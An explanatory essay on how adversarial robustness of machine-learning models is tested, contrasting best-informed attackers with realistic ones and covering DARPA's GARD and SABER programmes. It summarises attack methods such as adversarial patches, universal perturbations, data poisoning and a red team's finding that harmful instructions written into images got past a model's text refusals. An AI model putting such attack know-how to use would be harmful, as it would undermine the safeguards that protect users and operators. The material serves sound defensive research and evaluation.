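In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had earlier used such an attacker, but only to show that some defences failed even against it. The 2019 paper reports that the two regret not making this purpose explicit, and it discourages researchers from citing the earlier work to support such tests.

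### Why a slower attack does not count

Some defences slow attacks without making them fail. Athalye and colleagues hold that robustness "has not increased" if an attack takes one second against one model and ten seconds against another that is otherwise equally robust. Carlini and colleagues likewise see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

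Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could legitimately rely on making attacks require a lot of computation, as cryptography does. But breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours does not provide comparable protection.

This argument is strongest when one success is enough for the attacker. It is weaker when the attacker weighs the effort of each message against the reward, as the spammer does in the 2004 game between spammer and filter. That spammer might give up if disguising every message took ten times as much effort. Nasr and colleagues say they aim to study only whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break, so their tests do not measure this kind of deterrence.

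### The inclusion argument

The case for a powerful attacker also has a mathematical form. Let A(x) be the set of all inputs that attacker A can produce starting from an ordinary input x, and let f be the model. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define an error rate that, in this notation, is:

R(A) = average over (x, y) of [ max 1(f(x′) ≠ y), taken over all x′ in A(x) ]

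The term 1(f(x′) ≠ y) equals 1 if the model gets x′ wrong and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 whenever at least one input the attacker can use fools the model.

Now take an attacker B whose possible inputs are a subset of A's, so that B(x) ⊆ A(x) for every x. Any input with which B fools the model is also open to A. It follows that

R(B) ≤ R(A)

If the best-informed attacker can fool the model on 53 of 100 pictures, a less-informed attacker can fool it on at most 53. A defence that stops the best-informed attacker on every picture therefore also stops the less-informed one.

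The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge, so two attackers who can submit the same inputs have the same R even if only one of them has the weights. The less informed attacker may fail to find the inputs that work. A defence that truly withstands white-box attackers therefore also withstands attackers with query access to the same inputs. Real tests only approximate the maximum, though, and Tramèr and colleagues found that a query-based search sometimes beats one that uses the gradients. A white-box tester should run both, since an attacker with the weights can also send queries.

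The argument fails if B can produce an input that A cannot. For example, if A can change each pixel only by a small amount (an ℓ∞ budget) and B can add a sticker that changes a few pixels by more than that, then B(x) is not a subset of A(x), and a proof that the model withstands A does not show that it withstands B.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* tested this case with patterned spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels in pictures of faces. The researchers used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures, with ℓ∞ budgets of 4 and 8 and, in one variant, a budget raised in stages to 32. Even the best of these models got fewer than 40% of the faces right against strong versions of the spectacles attack. The researchers also tried randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common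 answer. Smoothing offers a guarantee against small ℓ2 changes, but its accuracy on the faces stayed below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. It did better on stop signs with stickers, at slightly above 60%, while the best adversarially trained model stayed under 50% against stronger attacks.

The same models were much more robust to the kind of attack they had trained on, so the likely cause was the mismatch between the changes used in training and those used in the new attack. The researchers added the spectacles and stickers to stored images, so the camera played no part, and they computed the patterns with full knowledge of the model. Testing against an attacker with exact control and complete knowledge can therefore still be the wrong test if the attacker's budget excludes the changes that matter.

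A change outside the budget can still be invisible. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" on certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output. The attack exceeds the budget without people noticing, and the defence issues a false certificate for the wrong answer.

Testers can repair the argument by enlarging A to include stickers as well as faint changes, but building a model that withstands both is harder. Tramèr and Boneh studied a simple task in which one input value usually matches the correct label and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A model that relies on the strong value withstands faint changes to every value but not a single large change, and the reverse is true of a model that adds up the weak values. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this task no model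 can beat a constant guess when its errors are averaged over the two attacks. On real images the conflict was milder, and models trained against several kinds of change usually made 5–10% more errors than models trained against one.

The inclusion argument also helps to assess the claim that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express a similar idea in *Position*, calling robustness to small changes "necessary" but "not sufficient". It is necessary when the real attacker can make all the small changes as well as others, as someone who uploads an image file can. An attacker who has only stickers cannot make all the small changes but can make some larger ones, so for this attacker the claim is a prediction that needs evidence.

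### Finding failures and measuring risk

A white-box test can show that a model has failures, but not how likely anyone is to exploit them. That depends on who would benefit, whether they could get the necessary input to the model, and what else they could do instead. R does not account for any of these factors. A robust accuracy of 0% means that the testers found a fooling input for every test picture, and it would still be 0% if no outsider could send the model any input.

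The case for testing defences against the best-informed attacker depends only on such tests being able to find failures. If a designer claims that no change within ε alters the model's answer, one counterexample refutes the claim, however unlikely a real attacker is to deliver it. Carlini and colleagues also give reasons to look for failures when no real attacker is involved. One is to learn how a system behaves at its worst. If it fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one. Another is to measure how far machine learning remains from human abilities.

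Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether a paper studies real-world security or seeks scientific understanding, and ask readers to judge it by that aim. The distinction is easy to miss because papers on small pixel changes often open with the example of a misread road sign. Carlini and colleagues use that example too, but concede in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

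### Limits that its holders admit

Athalye and colleagues advise that threat models "should not contain unrealistic constraints", such as making the attacker stop after a few thousand steps. They do accept some limits on the attacker. They tested each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen, and where a defence used random numbers, their attacker knew how the system drew them but not which ones it would draw.

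Carlini and colleagues call the usual budgets for small changes to an input "highly limited". In their checklist, they ask anyone who justifies a defence on security grounds to model a realistic adversary and to justify any limit on the size of the changes. By that standard, a defence for street cameras needs a threat model that describes someone who could attack a street camera. They also accept that if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors would do little harm, any accuracy lost on ordinary inputs by making a model robust may be unacceptable.

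Tramèr and colleagues say that breaking a defence does not show that the underlying technique is worthless. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) raises an objection that this caveat only partly answers: an attack paper can succeed against one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and attacks. The imbalance arises because a robustness claim covers every attack within its scope, so one successful attack refutes it. Reviewers could still value a defence that makes a narrower claim and meets it. Nasr and colleagues allow for something like this when they describe chatbot filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tested.

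With chatbots, full knowledge of the model gives the attacker less of an advantage. Gradients work poorly on text because an attacker has to swap whole words or word fragments and cannot change them slightly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues described gradient-based attacks on language models as still unreliable, and found that human testers often did better than automated methods. They nevertheless recommend that companies give those testers the details of every defence in the system.

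## The case for testing against the attackers that systems really face

People who object to testing against the best-informed attacker accept that such tests find real failures, but they argue that few attackers would ever use those failures because easier methods work. Training a defence costs money and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A company that pays to fix these failures may therefore end up with a worse product and just as many successful attacks.

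### Who needs an invisible change?

Justin Gilmer and four co-authors made the first part of this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had earlier introduced the fast gradient sign method. Gilmer and his co-authors sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, from those who can make only imperceptible changes to a given input to those who can submit anything. They then looked for real products that each kind of attacker might target, and found compelling examples for every kind except the one limited to imperceptible changes.

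For instance, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the video or add a wide border because viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some down.

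An attacker may still prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, but point out that the attacker can switch to an obvious change if the subtle one fails. They tested obvious changes on Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit model, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each picture, which required no access to the weights. The model made an error after a median of six tries.

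"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a simple "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they make the model wrong more often on ordinary inputs. An attacker would need about 20 tries on average against a model that is wrong 5% of the time, but only about eight against one that is wrong 12% of the time.

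Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in a separate passage of the paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method leads almost directly to an error in most undefended models, even though the inputs it produces are a tiny share of all possible inputs. A defence that removes those errors may therefore be worth using even if it causes some additional errors on ordinary inputs.

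### What attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company whose commercial system uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords.

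In July 2022 that system analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs aimed at the 40 most-imitated domains, and it sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through screenshots from about 4,600 of these cases until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. These pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. The phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Others left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

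The sample could easily have missed computed attacks, though. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain cases. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, so they would probably have passed over one with changes too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out the use of gradients and could be certain only by asking the attacker.

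The second case is Facebook's system for stopping spam. A spammer who posts a pornographic image with a link has to get past checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, and then for unusual behaviour before a classifier examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. The spammer chooses every pixel of the image but cannot freely query the classifier, because the checks for automated activity are meant to stop rapid, repeated attempts. Many papers instead assume a single classifier that reads a post and returns a verdict the attacker can see. The case study gives no figures for how many spammers get through.

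The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see each detector's score but not its code. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, and by that measure the winning team, with 320, needed the least. But that team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, made its last submission on day 42, while the single contestant who used 608 queries had finished by day 12. The dates exaggerate the difference in effort, since the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing, but they still show that an attack with few queries can take a lot of expert work.

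Other fraud has been just as technically simple. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes criminals who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese government tax office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. They impersonated real people and did not need to find a small change that the model would misread.

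Recent reports from people who test or secure AI systems also support testing against realistic attackers. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. It found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the team wrote the same kind of instructions on a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that prompts people write themselves to get around a chatbot's safeguards circulate much more widely online than computed ones.

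Some attackers target a model's software instead of exploiting its errors. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share trained models. Loading one could run the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Such models were still being found there in early 2025. Smith and Ingram argue that once attackers have access to a system, ordinary cyberattacks on its AI component are often more practical than computed adversarial examples.

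They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for that comparison and do not measure it themselves. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites the same work for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. The statement therefore has less support than the number of papers repeating it might suggest. Incident reports also undercount successful attacks, because victims can't report attacks they don't notice.

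This evidence doesn't show that attackers lack exact control of their inputs. The phishers wrote every byte of their pages, and Microsoft's testers chose every pixel of the pictures they submitted. Neither group needed gradients to use that control well. An attacker without gradients may also reach the same errors as a gradient-based test, but more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), for example, considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the ones that help.

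### What researchers study and what companies expose

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against those attacks, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% were mainly about attacks and 28% about defences. Experiments in 63% of the papers used image data, while only 5% of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers were already active. Only 20% ran experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention economic costs. Apruzzese and colleagues object to what the papers leave out as a group, though they don't consider the individual papers wrong.

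Practitioners had different priorities. In July 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that an attacker's main expense is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when plenty of more common attacks already got past detectors.

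The survey by Grosse and colleagues, which ran from April to July 2023, measured how often outsiders have the access that published attacks require. Only 4.1% of the 271 respondents, or about 11 people, described a system in which a third party could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system in which a third party could submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

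They also found a mismatch in the number of queries. Of 11 query-based attacks taken from an earlier review, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Most systems allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The 4.8% figure understates how many systems the published attacks could work on, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 24% of respondents reported limits above 1,000 or no limit at all.

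These figures probably understate exposure. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about access they knew of, and warn that the real threat may be higher. The 4.1% also covers only access by outsiders. The questionnaire treated employees and clients as a separate group, which includes many of the people best placed to reach a data stream.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Some invented numbers illustrate the economic argument. Suppose a company's model handles one million inputs, and attackers have altered 100 of them. A standard model is right on 95% of the ordinary inputs and none of the altered ones. A robust model is right on 88% of the ordinary inputs and 55% of the altered ones.

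| Errors per million inputs (invented figures) | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| On 999,900 ordinary inputs | 49,995 | 119,988 |
| On 100 attacked inputs | 100 | 45 |

The robust model makes about 70,000 more ordinary errors and prevents 55 attacked ones. It is worth having only if an attacked error costs at least 69,993 ÷ 55, or about 1,270, times as much as an ordinary one. In general, let p be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, z the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, and g the accuracy gained on attacked ones. The robust model breaks even when

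cost of an attacked error ÷ cost of an ordinary error = (1 − p)z ÷ (pg)

The ratio depends heavily on p. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice only if attackers alter more than about 11% of all inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for adversarial logit pairing, a published defence. By its designers' figures, the defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the kind of attack it was built to resist.

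Raff and colleagues set up their calculation in much the same way but are more generous to the robust model. They assume that it is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the break-even point is then simply

z = pA

where A is the standard model's accuracy. With a 95% accurate model and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points and must be at least 94.05% accurate. In the invented example, their assumption would raise the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs from 55% to 88%, but an attacked error would still have to cost about 800 times as much as an ordinary one.

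Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one. That seems high for adversarial training alone, since running a ten-step attack before each update multiplies the work by about 11. But even if robust training took no extra computation, the errors on ordinary inputs would remain.

They recommend that most companies not build robust models. This rests partly on their judgement that white-box attacks are very rare, as they did not measure the values they give for different attacks. They also accept that an error caused by an attack could cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one, which could make a robust model worthwhile even if attacks were rare. A bank may recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

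Attack rates also change, because attackers move to whichever routes are still open. Raff and colleagues say that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way in. If attackers in the invented example altered 10,000 inputs instead of 100, the required cost ratio would fall from about 1,270 to about 13. A company that starts work on a defence only after the rate rises may suffer heavy losses in the meantime.

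But the same behaviour can reduce the value of a robust model. If the attackers behind the 55 prevented errors can easily get what they want another way, the company has accepted 70,000 ordinary errors and is no safer. Robustness is therefore most valuable where the easier routes are already closed and a successful attack would be very profitable. Raff and colleagues give governments, banks and companies whose models end up inside many other products as examples. They also consider robust methods one of the few workable defences for antivirus software, since anyone can install a copy and study it.

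They suggest that companies unsure of their own attack rate have people check a random sample of the model's predictions. This would reveal frequent attacks if the checkers could recognise them, but rare ones are hard to catch. If, for example, one input in 10,000 were an attack, a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain no attacks about nine times out of ten.

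## The case for testing the whole system: DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

A deployed model is part of a larger system. A camera or microphone supplies its inputs, other software acts on its answers, and a person may be watching. Cost comparisons like the one by Raff and colleagues need an estimate of how much harm attacks would do to the whole system, which testing the model alone doesn't provide. Some researchers therefore want to test defences within the system and setting where people will use them.

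DARPA has funded two versions of this idea. In the GARD programme, researchers mostly used publicly available data to test defences against attackers whose aims and limits came from a described scenario. In SABER, which DARPA announced in March 2025, a team of attackers tries to disrupt real military vehicles in the field.

### What GARD added to the usual attacker

In its 2019 call for research proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA sorted attacks by where they enter the system. Some change a digital image already inside it, and DARPA described these as "most of the current adversarial AI field". Others are physical, such as stickers on a street sign. DARPA considered these especially important because they bypass any defence that protects only data already in the system. Encrypting the data sent from a camera, for instance, does not stop the camera from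 photographing a sign with a sticker on it.

DARPA wanted defences that could cope with a wider range of attackers:

- Some would poison the training data.
- Some would have white-box access, some only query access, and some neither. DARPA called the last case a blind attack and pointed out that it defeats any defence that only hides the model.
- Some would target audio or video. Every team had to defend models for still images and for at least one of these.
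- Some would try to make a model overlook an object, put it in the wrong place or make a wrong prediction, as well as mislabel it.
- Some would have limited time and computing power. DARPA objected that existing attacks "often unrealistically assume unbounded resources".

The last item conflicts with the view of Carlini, Athalye and their co-authors, who give a defence no credit for slowing an attack. DARPA wanted teams to measure the time and computing power each algorithm needed, partly because some defences have to work in real time.

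Because GARD was basic research, DARPA's call excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets. It also excluded the ordinary cybersecurity of systems that contain a model. GARD therefore tested what an attacker could do with access to a data stream, not how the attacker might gain that access.

DARPA also told the teams building defences not to invent new attacks. A separate evaluation team would collect published attacks, including any that appeared during the four-year programme, and adapt them to each test. No organisation could win contracts for both defence and evaluation, which kept the defence teams from judging their own work. But the rule against inventing attacks is in tension with the finding by Tramèr and colleagues that each new defence needs an attack designed by hand to beat it. The difficulty of GARD's tests depended on how much work the evaluators put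 into adapting the attacks.

### How an Armory scenario fixes the attacker

The evaluators' main product was Armory, software that runs attacks against a model and its defence and records the results. DARPA (2021) publicly released it with datasets and training material from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

Armory's *Scenarios* describes the situations in which the software tests a defence. In one, a model sorts overhead photographs into 45 kinds of scene as they arrive, while a human operator is half-watching or not watching. The attacker may want to hide a scene or draw attention to an unimportant one.

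Armory's designers derived the attacker's limits from this story. Because a person might glance at the screen, the change must not be obvious at a quick look. The attacker has to prepare it in advance, without knowing which photographs will arrive, and so can't use the usual method of computing a separate change for each picture. Instead, the attacker computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to many different pictures. The test still adds this pattern to stored image files, but the designers wanted to mimic the conditions of a physical attack.

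Other stories lead to different attackers:

| System under test | What the attacker can do | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead-photograph classifier | Adds one prepared pattern to every picture | Not obvious at a quick glance |
| Video classifier | Makes the video, so can tailor the change to it | Not obvious, or a visible patch that looks innocent |
| Speech recogniser | Adds sound to a recording | Less than a hundredth of the power of the speech |
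| Land classifier using radar and optical images | Alters one of the two images | A patch on less than 15% of the image |
| Traffic-sign classifier | Poisons training data that comes from outside suppliers | Not obvious, or a visible mark that looks innocent |

The attacker in the video scenario made the video, and so has almost exact control of the input. The land classifier tests the common hope that a second sensor in a system will protect the first. It did not in Armory's baseline results, where a patch on either image alone cut accuracy from 58% to 0%.

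The scenarios are less precise in places than the ℓ∞ budget they were meant to improve on. For the overhead photographs, Armory's designers told evaluators to judge for themselves how large a change would escape a quick glance, so two evaluators could choose different limits and get different scores for the same defence.

DARPA required at least one physical-world test in each of GARD's three phases and allowed the rest to be digital or simulated. Physical tests are hard to repeat, and the researchers tried to address this with two datasets. APRICOT has more than 1,000 photographs of scenes containing printed adversarial patches. Anyone can test a model on these photographs, but an attacker can't redesign the patches in them to beat a new defence. For DAPRICOT, photographers put a green screen where the patch would go and recorded the lighting, so software can insert a newly computed patch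 and adjust it to look printed. This allows adaptive attacks, but the results depend on how accurately the software simulates the printing and lighting.

### Scoring a defence

DARPA's main score was the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a defence recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

Here N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, P is its accuracy under attack without a defence, and M is its accuracy under attack with the defence. A defence that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that restores the original accuracy scores 1.

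Armory's baseline results for the overhead photographs give a worked example. The model was right on 93% of ordinary pictures, and the universal perturbation reduced this to 6%. The baseline defence was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from a picture and some of the attacker's pattern with it. With this defence the model got 40% of the attacked pictures right, so

DFOM = (0.40 − 0.06) ÷ (0.93 − 0.06) = 0.34 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.39

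That is above DARPA's target of 0.3 for the first phase. But the Armory team computed the perturbation on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one, without accounting for the compression, so the score overstates how well the defence works. If, hypothetically, an attack designed to survive compression lowered M to 0.10, the DFOM would be only 0.05. The same defence gave no protection against a universal patch.

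DARPA warned that a weak attack could make one of its secondary measures, N − M, look good even if the defence was poor. DFOM is harder to game in this way because it divides by the damage the attack does to the undefended model. But it does not protect against an attack that is strong on the undefended model and weak on the defended one, as in the JPEG example.

DFOM also leaves out the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. JPEG compression lowered that accuracy by only one percentage point, from 93% to 92%. A defence that reduced it by ten points could have the same DFOM, although by the economic argument such a defence might not be worth using.

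A second score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD), compares a new defence with an existing one, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues:

DIBD = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

where B is the accuracy under attack with the existing defence. A score above 1 means that the new defence recovers more. DARPA thought DIBD better suited to comparing results across scenarios, because some scenarios are harder to defend than others and the existing defence would struggle in those too. DARPA raised the targets for both scores in each phase:

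| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | above 0.3 | above 1.3 | above 1.3 |
| 2 (18 months) | above 0.7 | above 2 | above 10 |
| 3 (18 months) | above 0.95 | above 3 | above 100 |

DIBD equals the new defence's DFOM divided by the existing defence's DFOM. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so its DFOM is at most about 1. Even a perfect new defence could therefore meet the final target for sound and video only if the existing defence recovered less than about 1% of the lost accuracy. For images, the existing defence had to recover less than about a third.

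### How GARD ended

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to be finished, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both digital noise and physical attacks. The article gives no scores to compare with the targets.

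GARD's testing tools have a clearer legacy. Turek said that DARPA had passed some of them to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US military. According to Two Six Technologies' *Open source strategy*, its developers copied Armory in 2023 to start a new version for JATIC, a CDAO project that provides tools for testing AI, and then made that version Armory's next public release. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* offers it to anyone who wants to measure how a model performs under attack. JATIC also includes HEART, a selection of tools from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences that GARD's researchers had extended.

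The 2021 release also included a set of defences that Google researchers already knew to be broken. Other researchers can practise on them and learn how a proper evaluation exposes the faults. Draper, GARD's manager, told DARPA's news service that the programme was "taking a page from cryptography" by letting everyone test and attack its work. GARD agreed, at least on openness, with those who want to test against the best-informed attacker.

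### SABER's objection to "pristine control"

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes four kinds of test. The first covers the AI model, the second how the model works within a system, the third how well the system helps the people who use it, and the fourth how the whole system performs in realistic missions "against realistic adversaries". Armory mostly serves the first kind, while SABER attempts the fourth.

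DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), another call for proposals, criticised two assumptions in earlier research. Researchers often assume full access to a model's weights without asking how an attacker would get them. They also assume direct access to the model's inputs, which DARPA rejected for military systems: "pristine control of input data to a system is not a viable assumption". A battlefield attacker has to cope with the weather, the sensor's own processing, and the movement of both camera and target.

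DARPA concluded that earlier work gives only an upper bound on how well attacks would do in practice. That is reasonable for a particular attack, since a printed pattern will seldom do better in front of a camera than the same pattern inserted directly into the image. But the bound doesn't cover every kind of attack on the system. A model's accuracy under small pixel changes doesn't limit the harm from jamming a sensor or rewriting the weights, for the same reason that the inclusion argument fails for stickers.

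DARPA's *SABER* page describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The agency's announcement of the programme, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), says that laboratory findings don't necessarily show how well attacks would work in military operations. DARPA did not claim that laboratory attacks fail in the field.

SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, made a broader criticism in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, saying that testing has been "overly focused on the model". In slides that share the call's title, Bastian (2025) marked eight places where an enemy could attack a drone's AI. The enemy could arrange the surroundings so that the drone collects misleading training data, interfere with a sensor, or corrupt the link that carries the sensor's data. They could also break into the database, alter the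 model, or degrade the live feed that the model reads. Finally, they could probe the system for information about the model or place an adversarial patch in the drone's view.

Some of these routes give an attacker exact control of the inputs. An attacker who takes over the live feed, for example, becomes an insider in Draper's sense. But SABER's attackers have to gain this access themselves. Under DARPA's rules, nobody gives them passwords, a hidden way into a sensor or model weights in advance. To use a white-box attack, they would first have to steal the weights, which the call explicitly allows.

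The rule is looser in practice. In DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency told bidders that attackers would receive general information about each system. It also planned to try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", the term it used when asked about having no access to the model. These trials could be more informative than a strict rule, because if the same team attacks the same vehicle with and without the weights, the difference in damage directly measures how much keeping the weights secret protects the vehicle.

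### Attacking a vehicle and a drone

SABER consists of two exercises, each with four week-long experiments spread over nine months. In the first exercise, an autonomous vehicle drives cross-country to a destination while the attackers try to reduce its average speed. The vehicle is likely to carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the second, the attackers try to make a small helicopter-style drone fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The drone will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras.

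The outcome in both cases is what the machine does, rather than how many pictures its model gets right. A model with a robust accuracy of 0% might have little effect on the vehicle's speed if the planning software ignores mistakes that last a fraction of a second, or if the lidar shows that the way is clear. But one well-placed error could stop the vehicle for minutes. In Bastian's diagram of the vehicle, an attack directly affects the software that locates the vehicle and maps the ground around it, and only indirectly affects route planning, steering and speed.

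The exercises also keep some of the uncertainty that an enemy would face. Developers retrain these systems on newly collected data, so attackers can plant misleading data and hope that it ends up in the training set. DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee that the vehicle's developers would use the data from any particular attack. It also said that attackers would need to consider all of a vehicle's sensors together and that the exercises would examine how easily someone could notice an attack.

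DARPA excluded the large group of attacks that do damage without going through the AI components. The attackers may alter the model's weights or its sensor input to make the vehicle steer badly, but they may not take over the steering directly. This keeps SABER from becoming an ordinary hacking exercise. It also means the results will not show whether an enemy would bother to attack the AI at all, the question Smith and Ingram raised about ordinary cyberattacks.

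SABER doesn't develop defences either. DARPA told bidders that it wanted to find vulnerabilities and that making the vehicles more robust was out of scope, although the vehicles' developers would receive feedback. SABER tests any defence already in a vehicle along with everything else, but it has no equivalent of DFOM to isolate what the defence contributed.

### Measuring the attackers

SABER's score applies to the attacking team. DARPA calls it AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE, and Bastian's slides write it as R:

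R = 1 ÷ (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to one and reflect each factor's importance in the exercise. Quick, cheap and damaging attacks make the denominator small and R large.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that performance has a weight of 0.5 and time and cost have 0.25 each. The vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour when left alone and 15 under attack, so P is 0.75. If T is 0.6 and C is 0.4, then

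R = 1 ÷ (0.375 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6

If the attackers improve their method and slow the vehicle to 10 kilometres an hour, P falls to 0.5 and R rises to 2.0. They can also reach 2.0 by halving the time and the cost, without slowing the vehicle any further. DARPA wanted the metric to show such trade-offs between different attacks instead of one best answer. A cheap attack that an enemy can repeat every day may matter more than a devastating one that takes months to prepare.

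With these weights, however, an "attack" that takes no time, costs nothing and does no harm also gets an R of 2.0, because its P is 1 and its T and C are 0. It would beat the first real attack. DARPA could prevent this by giving performance more weight, or through the way it scales time and cost, which it planned to decide after the first experiment in each exercise.

Bastian describes 1/R as a proxy for the security risk of using the system. In the example, 1/R falls from 0.625 to 0.5 as the attackers get better, so a lower value must mean a higher risk.

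The first experiment in each exercise sets a baseline with existing tools. In the next three, DARPA aims to raise R by 10%, 20% and 40% over that baseline. Meeting these targets would support Bastian's hypothesis that a team with specialised tools can assess these systems better than a team without them. It would not show whether the vehicle is safe, because R also rises when the attackers merely save money. DARPA may also change the weights between exercises, which would mean that scores for the vehicle and the drone were not comparable.

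### Contracts and the wait for results

DARPA had hoped to start SABER in November 2025, but the contracts came later. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026 and Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

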